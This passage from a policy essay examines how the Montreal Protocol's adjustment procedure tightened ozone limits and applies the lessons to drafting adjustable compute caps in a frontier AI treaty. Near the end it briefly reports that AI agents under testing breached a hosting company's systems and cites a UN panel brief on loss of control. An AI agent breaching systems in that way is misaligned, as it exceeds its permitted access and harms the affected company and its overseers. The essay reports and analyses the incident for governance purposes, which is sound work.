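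A University of Oregon web copy of the 1997 adjustments has a more puzzling heading, which marks them as "not in force for the United States". That can't be right for methyl bromide, because the United States ratified the Copenhagen Amendment in 1994 and an adjustment needs no further consent. The compiler may have confused the adjustments with the same meeting's Montreal Amendment, which the United States didn't ratify until October 2003.

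### CFCs: from a 50 per cent cut to a ban

The 1987 text required industrial countries to hold their consumption of the five main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. According to DeSombre, there was no obvious substitute when talks began, and companies expected any replacement to be expensive.

The evidence that CFCs destroy ozone grew stronger soon after governments signed the Protocol. In August and September 1987, American research aircraft had flown into the Antarctic ozone hole and found the least ozone where there was the most chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine from CFCs attacks ozone. NASA released the results two weeks after the signing. In March 1988, a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the populated middle latitudes of the northern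 hemisphere. Later that month, DuPont, the largest CFC maker, announced that it would stop producing them.

Substitutes arrived faster than most companies had expected. Electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with solvents that were water-based or made from citrus peel, and sometimes found they could skip the cleaning. Chemical companies were building the first plants for HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine. In 1989 the treaty's technology panel, a forerunner of TEAP, concluded that it was feasible to cut CFC use by more than 95 per cent by 2000.

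The parties adopted limits in line with that finding in June 1990. Industrial countries had to cut CFCs to 50 per cent of the 1986 level from 1995, to 15 per cent from 1997 and to zero from 2000. The adjusted text, which the British government published in its Treaty Series (1991), also committed the parties to review the situation in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". Supporters of a faster phase-out therefore did not need to persuade anyone to reopen the subject.

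In October 1991 the scientific panel reported ozone losses in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun. In February 1992 NASA announced record levels of chlorine monoxide over the northern United States and Canada, and warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic. No large hole appeared that spring, but within days of the warning President George H. W. Bush announced that American production would end by the end of 1995. The technology panel had meanwhile concluded that industrial countries could end almost all use between 1995 and 1997 if they had enough HCFCs, the less harmful gases that many companies planned to use in the meantime. In November 1992 the parties brought the ban forward to January 1996.

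The table compares the three schedules for industrial countries. Each figure is the allowed consumption of the five main CFCs as a percentage of the 1986 level.

| Year | 1987 text | After the 1990 round | After the 1992 round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | 100, then 80 from July | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
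| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 to 2010, each year | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for 1993 to 2010, in years of 1986 consumption | 10.75 | 3.45 | 1.5 |

The total for the 1990 schedule, for example, is two years at 100 per cent, two at 50 and three at 15, or 2 + 1 + 0.45 = 3.45. On this measure, the 1990 round removed about 68 per cent of the consumption that the 1987 text would have allowed up to 2010, and the 1992 round removed another 18 per cent. The totals cover permitted rather than actual consumption and leave out exemptions for essential uses.

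None of the CFC cuts agreed in 1990 took effect, because the 1992 limits replaced them in September 1993, more than a year before the first cut was due. If the 1990 round reduced consumption, it did so by changing what companies and governments expected. Companies had good reason to believe that the 1987 limits would be replaced and that the 1990 limits might be too.

The 1990 round also loosened one limit. The parties deleted the cut to 80 per cent that was due in July 1993 and set no other cut before 1995, so industrial countries could have stayed at their full 1986 level for 18 months longer. The 1992 round shortened this extension to six months by setting the limit at 25 per cent from January 1994. Those six months probably made little difference, because many users had already switched. Still, a drafter who compares only the end dates of two schedules could miss a change like this.

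The 1996 ban also let factories in industrial countries keep making CFCs for export to meet the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries, at first up to 15 per cent of the factories' 1986 production. In 1999 the parties replaced that allowance with each producer's average output for this purpose in 1995 to 1997. They then cut it to 80 per cent of the average from 2003, 50 per cent from 2005, 15 per cent from 2007 and zero from 2010, 14 years after the ban began. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* and the texts printed with it show these cuts.

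Developing countries had to stop using CFCs in 2010. In 1995 the parties decided that these countries would follow the 1990 schedule with a ten-year delay, rather than the 1992 schedule, which had brought the industrial countries' ban forward by four years. With the same delay, the 1992 schedule would have started the developing countries' ban in 2006.

### HCFCs in 2007

The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 put controls on HCFCs, with long deadlines because companies needed these chemicals to replace CFCs. Developing countries had to keep their consumption at or below its 2015 level from 2016, but faced no further cut until the ban in 2040. The 2015 baseline gave governments that expected to need HCFCs a reason to let consumption grow until then.

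Around 2001, delegates noticed that HCFC production and use in China and India were following the earlier path of CFCs. Some suggested an earlier phase-out, but developing countries strongly opposed it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). The Federated States of Micronesia, a small Pacific state worried about climate change, helped start a new campaign in 2007. Because HCFCs are strong greenhouse gases, Micronesia could present an ozone measure as a climate measure too. The campaign took about six months, roughly the minimum that the notice rule allows, but the change came six years after the first attempt.

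Governments brought six proposals to the September meeting. Micronesia, Mauritania, Mauritius and the United States each had their own, Argentina and Brazil had a joint one, and Iceland, Norway and Switzerland had another. The sponsors disagreed about the base year, the size of the intermediate cuts and funding. The United States wanted a baseline of 2008 and 2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009 and 2010 or later, which would give them a higher limit if their use kept growing.

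Stephen Andersen, a co-chair of TEAP, told the meeting that the panel recommended an accelerated phase-out, which seems to conflict with TEAP's duty to stay out of policy. A TEAP task force warned that the climate benefit of accelerating would depend on developing substitutes with a low warming effect. Lambert Kuijpers, a co-chair of the task force, acknowledged that it had not examined whether the available alternatives were cost-effective.

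Governments drew different conclusions from this. Kuwait called an early phase-out unrealistic because Asian cities were growing quickly and alternatives were lacking. The European Community replied that alternatives existed for most uses. Japan argued that stopping leaks would do as much good. The parties tightened the limits and, at the same meeting, agreed to Kuwait's request that TEAP study alternatives for difficult climates and places such as deep mines. The expert study of one of the main objections therefore came after the decision, which supports the view that the assessment requirement in Article 2(9) is easy to satisfy.

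An open group discussed the proposals on Monday afternoon, and a smaller closed group negotiated from Tuesday to Friday. Funding took up much of the week. Brazil and Argentina wanted a legal link between the new limits and the funding, while Japan wanted contributions to the Multilateral Fund to stay at their existing level. The parties settled on a promise that the fund's money would be "stable and sufficient" to cover all the extra costs of complying. Nobody had worked out those costs yet because the fund had no guidelines for estimating them.

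In the other part of the deal, developing countries got the later baseline of 2009 and 2010 and accepted deeper cuts in return. The group reached agreement early on Friday evening, and the meeting adopted the package and ended at 10:54 p.m. Governments outside the closed group had a few hours to read a text that would bind them, although the original proposals had been available for six months.

China, the largest HCFC producer, had been the main opponent. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, it was more flexible than some expected and obtained commitments on funding and access to alternatives. Russia said the new schedule would be difficult because it could not draw on the fund, but did not actively oppose it. Other governments had their own reasons to agree. Some delegates feared that the fund would shrink or disappear once the CFC phase-out ended in 2010, and the HCFC phase-out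 gave it more projects to pay for. Observers suspected that the American delegation wanted a climate success before high-level climate meetings in Washington and New York later that month.

The table shows the old and new limits on consumption. For industrial countries, the percentages refer to a baseline built from 1989 consumption.

| From | Industrial, old | Industrial, new | Developing, old | Developing, new |
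| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 35% | 25% | No limit | No limit |
| 2013 | 35% | 25% | No limit | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
| 2015 | 10% | 10% | No limit | 90% of that average |
| 2016 | 10% | 10% | 2015 level | 90% |
| 2020 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2015 level | 65% |
| 2025 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2015 level | 32.5% |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 2015 level | 2.5% a year on average |
| 2040 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For consumption in industrial countries, the 2007 adjustment brought the phase-out forward mostly in name, although many delegates described it as a decade's advance for everyone. The old schedule already allowed only 0.5 per cent from 2020, and since 1995 countries could use that only to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. The 2007 text sets the 2020 limit at zero but permits the same 0.5 per cent for the same purpose until 2030. Only the consumption ceiling for 2010 to 2014 fell. The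 parties also added cuts in production, which had previously only been frozen. The industry association EFCTC expected little effect in the European Union, where the law already banned the sale and use of newly made HCFCs from 2010.

The limits tightened most for developing countries. The old schedule would have let them consume at their 2015 level in each of the 24 years from 2016 to 2039. The new limits for those years add up to 8.7 years of consumption at the average level of 2009 and 2010. That would be a cut of nearly two-thirds if consumption had stopped growing in 2010, and a larger cut if it had kept growing.

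China's legal position shows how adjustments depend on earlier amendments. China joined the Copenhagen Amendment in 2003, so the new consumption limits applied to it. The first limits on HCFC production came with the Beijing Amendment of 1999, and China is not on the Tractatenblad's June 2008 list of states that had accepted that amendment. China could therefore have argued that the new production limits did not bind it yet. It ratified the Beijing Amendment in 2010, before the first of those limits applied in 2013.

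### Binding quickly and acting quickly

An adjustment can become binding on all governments within months but take years to affect any factory. The table gives both intervals, counted from the day of adoption.

| Round | Until the adjustment was binding | Until the first new limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | 8 months | 54 months for the first CFC cut, later replaced |
| 1992 | 10 months | 13 months |
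| 1997 | 9 months | 15 months |
| 2007 | 8 months | 27 months for industrial countries, 63 for developing ones |

The first interval hardly varies, because the treaty's procedure largely determines it. The second depends on how much time the parties want to give industry. In 2007 they gave developing countries more than five years before the freeze and more than seven before the first cut. A faster procedure would not have shortened those periods.

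The 1992 round is the clearest evidence that the procedure's speed mattered. The parties adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting. The adjusted limits began to apply in January 1994, but the amendment entered into force only on 14 June 1994, according to InforMEA's *The Copenhagen Amendment (1992)* (1992), and then only for the states that had ratified it. If the new CFC limits had needed ratification at the same pace, they would not have been in force in any state by their January starting date.

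Speed mattered less in 2007, because an amendment that moved as fast as the Copenhagen Amendment would have entered into force in spring 2009, before the first new limit in 2010. The adjustment's advantage was that it immediately bound all 178 of the 191 parties that had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, at least for consumption. China had taken more than ten years to join that amendment. A similar delay after 2007 would have kept China, the largest producer, outside the new limits until about 2018.

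An adjusted limit can take effect too soon. In December 1995 the parties lowered the cap on HCFC consumption in industrial countries. The cap consists of a country's HCFC consumption in 1989 plus a small share of its CFC consumption that year, and the parties cut that share from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent. For a country with 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 2,000 of HCFCs in 1989, the cap fell from 5,100 to 4,800. The cap applied to calendar years starting with 1996, but the change entered into force around the middle of that year. A company that had planned its imports in January could have found the national limit lower in August. The change was small, and few countries were likely to be near the cap. With a larger cut, a drafter would want the new limit to start with the next full control period.

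An adjustment can influence industry years before its first limit takes effect. A refrigerator factory may run for decades, so its owner cares about the limit in ten years as well as next year's. At the 2007 meeting, Norway counted "credible signals to industry" among the reasons for the Protocol's success. Adjustments probably sent a more credible signal because they didn't depend on ratification, which might fail. It is hard to say how much investment they changed, since national laws often sent the same signal.

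### Methyl bromide and failed proposals

The schedule for methyl bromide changed faster than any other except the one for CFCs. The Copenhagen Amendment only froze use of the chemical in industrial countries from 1995. In 1995 the parties agreed to cut it to 75 per cent of the 1991 level in 2001, 50 per cent in 2005 and zero in 2010. In 1997, before any of these cuts applied, they replaced them, as they had done with the first CFC cuts. The new limits were 75 per cent in 1999, 50 per cent in 2001, 30 per cent in 2003 and zero in 2005.

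The yearly exemptions for critical uses then weakened the ban. The parties approved about 7,500 tonnes for 2008. At their 2006 meeting, every government that challenged the expert committee's figures obtained more than the committee had recommended for some uses. In September 2007 the parties approved about 4,400 tonnes for 2009, and the total for the large users was below the committee's recommendation. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the United States received 3,962 tonnes, 20 per cent less than it had requested, and had to subtract whatever it could take from stocks.

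Even so, the 1997 adjustment seems to have reduced what growers could use. Under the 1995 schedule, the United States could have consumed 50 per cent of its 1991 level each year from 2005 to 2009. Under the 1997 adjustment, exemptions allowed it 35 per cent in 2005 and at most about 16 per cent in 2009. When a treaty allows exemptions, comparing the old and new ban dates overstates the effect of the change.

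Developing countries had to freeze methyl bromide in 2002, cut it by 20 per cent in 2005 and stop in 2015. In 2004 the European Community proposed further interim cuts. The parties put the plan off again in December 2005 and never adopted it, so the current text has no step between 2005 and 2015. The plan asked developing countries for deeper cuts while rich countries were requesting thousands of tonnes for their own farmers, which must have made it hard to defend.

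In 2007 Kenya also failed to win support for a decision against unwanted exports of old methyl bromide stocks to developing countries. Other governments thought that import licences could handle the problem and that the draft's new reporting duties would be a burden. Kenya withdrew the draft and planned to return in 2008 with an adjustment to the amounts that industrial countries may produce for developing ones. The treaty's provisions on those amounts have not changed since 1999, so Kenya either never proposed the adjustment or failed to get it adopted.

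There is an official list of successful adjustments but not of failed ones, which makes the procedure look more effective than it is. A rejected proposal can still pass later. The parties rejected a faster HCFC phase-out when it first came up but accepted it six years later under the same voting rule, after the climate argument and the promise of money had changed what governments stood to gain.

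### Loosening a limit in 2018

The last round made life easier for some users of HCFCs. Under the 2007 text, industrial countries could consume up to 0.5 per cent of their baseline each year from 2020 to 2029, but only to service refrigerators and air conditioners that already existed in 2020. In November 2018 the parties added three more uses within the same 0.5 per cent:

- servicing fire-suppression and fire-protection equipment that existed in 2020;
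- solvents for making rocket engines;
- medical sprays for treating burns.

The parties also added a clause that lets them permit further production or consumption for essential uses, with no fixed ceiling. The treaty already had such clauses for CFCs and several other chemicals.

The parties had planned to consider these changes since the 2007 agreement, in which they promised to consider exemptions for industrial countries by 2015 and to review the need for servicing in 2015. They finished about three years late, but still in time for the 2020 limit. If the changes had been made by amendment instead of adjustment, some countries would probably have reached January 2020 without the extra permissions, and owners of older fire-protection systems might have had no legal supply of new gas.

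The 2018 adjustment is the best precedent for reading Article 2(9) as a power to loosen limits as well as tighten them. The parties gave industrial countries more freedom without reducing any of their HCFC limits, whereas the wider methyl bromide exception of 1997 came with an earlier ban. Nobody seems to have treated the 2018 change as beyond the parties' powers.

The 2018 adjustment also complicates the case for a clause that permits only tightening. Such a clause would protect a limit from later majorities with weaker ambitions, but it would also prevent the parties from correcting an oversight like the one about burn sprays. A drafter could allow narrow exceptions that have an end date and a ceiling that cannot be raised. The three new uses from 2018 would meet those conditions because the allowance stays at 0.5 per cent and ends in 2030, but the exception for essential uses would not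 because it is open-ended.

### No adjustment since 2018

The secretariat lists no adjustments after the 2018 round, and its account of the November 2026 meeting mentions none. This is partly because the parties have little left to tighten, since most ozone-depleting substances already have a limit of zero. For those, the remaining problems are old equipment, unexplained emissions and uses the limits don't cover, and an earlier phase-out date would not solve any of them.

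HFCs are an exception because the parties have not changed the schedules they agreed in Kigali in 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) still lists those schedules as current. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs fell in 2024 after a peak in 2023. That suggests at least some countries could phase down HFCs faster.

Faster HFC cuts seem to be at the campaigning stage. Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026) wrote in *10 Years After Kigali*, published by the Natural Resources Defense Council in October, that it was time to "start thinking about ways to accelerate climate progress". Industrial countries must cut HFCs to 30 per cent of their baseline from January 2029. To lower that figure without an extraordinary meeting or a special starting date, the parties would have to adopt an adjustment at their 2027 meeting, so that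 it could enter into force in 2028. A government would need to submit the proposal by about spring 2027.

### What the tighter limits achieved

The most useful estimates compare the 1987 limits with the later ones. Harry Slaper and colleagues did this in *Nature* in 1996, using a model that links emissions to ozone loss, ozone loss to ultraviolet light, and ultraviolet light to skin cancer. In their model, the incidence of skin cancer quadrupled by 2100 without any treaty and doubled with the 1987 limits. With the limits agreed by 1992, it rose by almost 10 per cent at its peak, around 2060, and then fell. The changes made in London and Copenhagen therefore account for the difference between a doubling and a modest, temporary rise.

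The study doesn't show how much of this is due to adjustments, because its 1992 scenario combines them with two amendments. The adjustments ended the use of the main CFCs and halons, while the amendments added controls on carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform, HCFCs and methyl bromide. The model also compares sets of rules under assumptions about how the world would follow them, so it doesn't show what companies would have done if the parties had kept the 1987 limits.

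Most other well-known figures compare today's treaty with no treaty. EPA's model, for instance, estimates that the Protocol prevents about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths among people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100. These totals include the benefits of the original 50 per cent cut and every amendment, so we can learn very little from them about the adjustment clause.

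The estimate for the 2007 round is easier to attribute, because it compares an old and a new schedule for the same chemicals. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin cited "some statistics" that the faster HCFC phase-out could prevent emissions equal to 18 to 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. It compared the upper figure to five times the reductions under the Kyoto Protocol's first period, but named no model and gave no assumptions. The estimate would depend heavily on how fast HCFC use was expected to grow and on what replaced it.

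HFCs often replaced HCFCs. The 2007 adjustment probably contributed to the rapid growth of HFCs, so its net climate benefit was smaller than an estimate that assumes harmless substitutes. The parties had foreseen this risk and told the Multilateral Fund to favour substitutes that affected the climate less. They could not limit HFCs without an amendment, which they adopted nine years later.

The Ozone Secretariat reports that the Kigali Amendment's schedule should prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with a projection in which HFC emissions almost triple between 2020 and 2050. None of this comes from adjustments, because the parties have never adjusted the HFC limits. The figure is larger than the one for the 2007 round, but the two use different baselines and periods, so they don't show whether amendments or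 adjustments achieve more.

No published study appears to separate the effect of all adjustments from that of all amendments. A modeller could start by keeping every amendment and removing every adjustment, in which case the main CFCs would stay at 50 per cent of their 1986 level in industrial countries indefinitely, and halons would stay frozen. But the two kinds of change also worked together, so any split would have to divide their joint effects somewhat arbitrarily. The Multilateral Fund, which an amendment created, paid developing countries to meet limits that adjustments had tightened, and several adjustments sped up the phase-out of chemicals that amendments had added.

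The harder assumption would be what companies and national governments would have done without the adjustments. DuPont announced its exit from CFCs two years before the London meeting, and the United States chose its 1995 deadline nine months before the Copenhagen one. If others would have followed anyway, the adjustments mainly recorded a change already under way, but they deserve much more of the credit if others would have waited for a rule that bound their competitors.

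## Drafting an adjustment clause for frontier AI limits

An adjustment changes a number that is already in the treaty, so anyone drafting such a clause for AI must first decide what the numbers are. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. They want governments to stop AI development before it produces systems far more capable than people. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also requires monitoring of any chip cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

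### Which numbers a vote could move

A treaty could also set a capability threshold (a test result above which a model faces restrictions) or require a wait between training a model and using it. The table shows what the parties could change by vote if an AI treaty separated adjustments from amendments the same way the Montreal Protocol does.

| Quantity | A vote could change | An amendment would have to add |
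| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on training compute | The number of operations | Limits on running finished models, or on research |
| Limit on unmonitored chips | The number of chips | Control of a kind of hardware the treaty doesn't cover |
| Capability threshold | The pass mark on a named test | A test for a different ability |
| Required wait | The number of days | Conditions to meet before the wait can end |

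The cap on training compute is the closest match to an ozone limit. Ozone limits apply to a country's yearly total, but the compute cap in these drafts applies to each training run and is the same everywhere, so the parties need no base years and no slower schedule for developing countries. The cap also doesn't limit how many runs a country carries out.

The treaty text has to define how to count operations before anyone votes on the limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposed a cap of 10²⁴ operations, but defined an operation as a calculation with 32-bit numbers. Developers often train with shorter numbers because chips process them faster, and on a literal reading those calculations might not count. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual total, whichever is higher.

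The cap and the chip limit depend on each other. At full speed, 16 H100s need about two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations, which is why the draft can leave them unmonitored. If the parties cut the cap to 10²³, the same chips could break it in about ten weeks. To restore the two-year margin, the parties would have to lower the chip limit from 16 to fewer than two. They couldn't do this overnight, because governments need time to find and move hardware, whereas a company can stop a training run the same day. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for the first round of moving chips into monitored sites.

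Small differences in wording can decide which limits the parties can change by vote. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters so that developers can't spread a large training run over many small sites. Scher and colleagues include memory in their definition of a cluster, so the parties could change the memory figure by adjustment. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a cluster only by speed. Under a clause as narrow as Article 2(9), adding a memory limit to that text would require an amendment.

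A capability threshold would be closer to what governments care about. The MIRI group would prefer one, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing afterwards is also unreliable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that rewording a test question can significantly change a model's score. A required wait seems simpler because the parties would vote only on a number of days, but if it applies only to models stronger than those already in use, someone would still have to measure which models are stronger.

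Developers can also improve a trained model's results by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A training cap doesn't restrict this, however low the parties set it. If this became the main source of dangerous abilities, the parties would have a fast procedure but no relevant limit to adjust, as the Montreal Protocol's parties did with HFCs before the Kigali Amendment.

Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by making more things adjustable. Their draft restricts research that could make AI more capable, and lets the treaty's technical body propose changes to the definition of restricted research through the same procedure as changes to numerical limits. This is a much larger power than moving a cap, because it determines what scientists may study. A cautious drafter would probably reserve it for amendments.

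### How fast a fixed cap loosens

A tonne of CFC-11 destroys about as much ozone today as it did in 1987, but a unit of training compute yields more capability over time because developers keep finding better methods and data. Because of this algorithmic progress, a fixed cap on compute would permit more capable models every year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to a cap that the parties leave unchanged.

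| Fall in compute needed per year | Cap is looser after one year by | After two years by | Time for the cap to become twice as loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× (low end) | 2× | 4× | 12 months |
| 10× (best guess) | 10× | 100× | 3.6 months |
| 50× (high end) | 50× | 2,500× | 2.1 months |

The best guess is that after one year, a developer who stays within 10²⁴ operations could train a model that would have needed 10²⁵ when the treaty began, and after two years, one that would have needed 10²⁶. For comparison, the EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶.

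The ozone procedure has taken 20 or 21 months on average, and a compute cap would become about 50 times looser in that time. A cap tightened only enough to match the evidence at the time of the vote would be far out of date when it took effect. Parties would therefore have to vote for the cap they expected to need two years later.

Measurements of what AI systems can do suggest a similar but smaller mismatch. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks, in hours of a skilled person's time, that the best models can complete half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. On that trend, models that can manage one-day tasks when the evidence appears would manage seven-day tasks a year later and 48-day tasks after two years. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN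 panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in the Express Tribune, cites the UN's scientific panel on AI for a doubling time of four to seven months, or growth of between 3 and 8 times in a year.

A cap on compute would slow this down, however. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more compute. If the cap stopped the growth in compute and software kept improving at the same rate, task length would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of sevenfold, and one-day tasks would become six-day tasks after two years. That would be less change than the sevenfold trend implies, but still a lot for a procedure as slow as the ozone treaty's.

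### Why the factor is so hard to measure

Estimates of algorithmic progress disagree by much more than estimates of ozone-depleting potential ever did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a rate at which a fixed cap would become twice as loose every two months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that reached the same capability with less compute and finds yearly gains from 2 to 400 times. The median is around 10, but the study calls this method quite unreliable.

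One cause is that companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and too little is public about the later stages of training to work out a trend. The usual tests also become too easy within a few years, so researchers can't follow one measure for long. Statistical assumptions are another cause. Epoch AI reports a criticism that its earlier model treated all companies as equally efficient, which could mean the true growth rate is as much as nine times lower than published.

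*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whichever factory made it, but a run of 10²⁴ operations at the most efficient company could match a run of 6 × 10²⁵ at the least efficient. If the parties set a single factor for converting compute into capability, based on the best company's methods, it would be too strict for the rest. A factor based on the average would give the most efficient company the loosest limit, which is probably the opposite of what the parties want.

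The ozone treaty handles differences between chemicals with a table, and an AI treaty could try the same for training methods. The method in general use when the treaty begins would have the factor 1, and one that needs a tenth of the compute would have the factor 10:

counted compute = operations performed × factor for the method

This could build on Scher and colleagues' proposal for a list of approved techniques for runs that need inspectors' approval. But a ban on 10²⁴ counted operations would give companies a strong reason to describe a new method as an old one. Another difficulty is that the benefit of a new training method may depend on the data and the size of the run, whereas the ozone treaty can add up separate gases.

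*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the largest algorithmic gains of the past decade came from a few changes that help big training runs far more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with more than 3,000-fold at the scale of recent large models. Some of the measured progress may therefore have come from increasing compute, and that part would stop if a treaty stopped the increase.

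The *Secret Sauce* study partly supports this. It attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over its sample, while improvements that all developers shared raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But it also finds that the compute needed for more modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, and a treaty that caps compute below the present frontier would put developers in that range. One likely reason for the difference is that small models can be trained on the output of large ones, a method that the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* leave out. Developers could still use existing large models this way after a cap took effect, unless the treaty also restricted the practice.

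Drafters therefore have to base the factor on measurements made near the cap and repeated after the treaty starts. A figure from the unrestricted frontier in 2026 might be several times too high or too low.

### Letting the cap fall between votes

The parties could also write a formula into the treaty, so that the cap falls without a vote. If they assume that the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then

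cap after *t* years = starting cap ÷ *g*ᵗ

With *g* = 10, a cap of 10²⁴ becomes 10²³ after one year and 10²² after two. If the cap is lowered monthly, each cut is about 17 per cent. With *g* = 3, each monthly cut is about 9 per cent.

The formula works perfectly only if *g* is right. The next table shows how permissive the cap would be after two years, relative to the start. A value of 1 means the cap still permits the same capability, and a value below 1 means it has become stricter.

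| True progress per year | No formula | Formula assumes 3× | Formula assumes 10× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 4 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 10× | 100 | 11 | 1 |
| 50× | 2,500 | 278 | 25 |

A formula with a cautious rate of 3 looks like the best starting point. If progress is tenfold, the formula leaves the parties an 11-fold error to correct by vote instead of a 100-fold one. If progress is only twofold, the cap becomes about twice as strict as they intended, which is tolerable. With a rate of 10, the same slow progress would make the cap 25 times too strict.

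Every compute cap eventually falls to a level that inspectors can't enforce, and it reaches that level sooner if the formula lowers it quickly. In the MIRI draft, runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. If that threshold also fell tenfold a year, it would be at 10²⁰ after two years, and a single H100 could pass it in a little over a day. Inspectors can watch large data centres, but they could hardly watch everyone who owns one chip. Barnett describes the extreme case, in which one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model and limits on compute no longer work.

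To delay that point, both Barnett and the MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods. These restrictions would slow the progress that the formula is meant to offset, so parties that adopt them should start with a lower rate and raise it if measurements show that progress has continued.

Existing proposals rely on reviews instead of a formula. Miotti's treaty requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and states that dangerous AI will need less compute over time. If progress is tenfold a year, a cap could be ten times looser by the time of each review. The articles on these reviews also don't specify what majority can change the cap. A separate article assigns adjustments to an international agency, but the treaty only obliges governments to negotiate about creating that agency, so the cap could remain at 10²⁴ for years.

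Scholefield and colleagues, in their survey of proposals, cite the researchers Heim and Koessler, who want revisions as often as every couple of months. Few treaty conferences could meet that often. The EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and a vetoed California bill all assigned an agency or official to update their thresholds, but such delegation is easier within one legal system than among sovereign states.

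Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that places models under strict oversight once they cross the threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of each model and of the company's security, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Setting the threshold too low would do less harm than under a ban, because harmless models above it would be audited rather than prohibited, so the parties could more easily err on the strict side. They would still have to lower the threshold as methods improve, because some dangerous models would escape the audit if it were too high.

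### Who would supply the number

TEAP answers narrow technical questions from the parties to the Montreal Protocol. Two international bodies now produce scientific assessments of AI, but both have a much broader task and neither is attached to a treaty.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 independent experts from all regions and first met in March 2026. Its preliminary report in July covered seven areas, including progress in AI science, education, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence about AI is clear. This is a reason not to copy an assessment condition that makes governments wait for a full report.

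The panel can also work quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released its assessment on 21 September, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). TEAP took ten months to produce its 2026 report on HFC-23, although it had to collect data from governments first. The UN panel's brief discussed how people could lose control of AI agents and what other high-risk industries do to prevent accidents, but it contained no calculation that parties could use to set a cap.

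The *International AI Safety Report* is closer to what a treaty would need, because it concentrates on the most capable systems and their risks. Britain's AI institute published the first edition in January 2025, with contributions from 33 countries. The report summarises existing research, so its estimate of algorithmic progress can be no better than the studies it draws on. Over two years, a fixed limit would loosen 36-fold at the top of the report's range, sixfold a year, and 100-fold at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year.

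Neither body can make a company hand over its training records. TEAP can't either, but it can use atmospheric measurements. An AI panel would have no equivalent and would have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

The technical body in the MIRI draft would have this access. Developers would have to give it their code and a compute estimate before any training run above 10²² FLOP, show its staff the data, and supply copies of the model on request. Its staff could then test the models and see how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. This would produce a factor measured at the scale where the cap applies, which is better evidence than anything now available.

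The weakness of this design is that the same organisation measures progress, proposes changes to the cap and, in an emergency, imposes them. By contrast, TEAP only advises. An AI treaty could instead give inspectors' data to a separate panel that publishes the factor and has no power over the limits.

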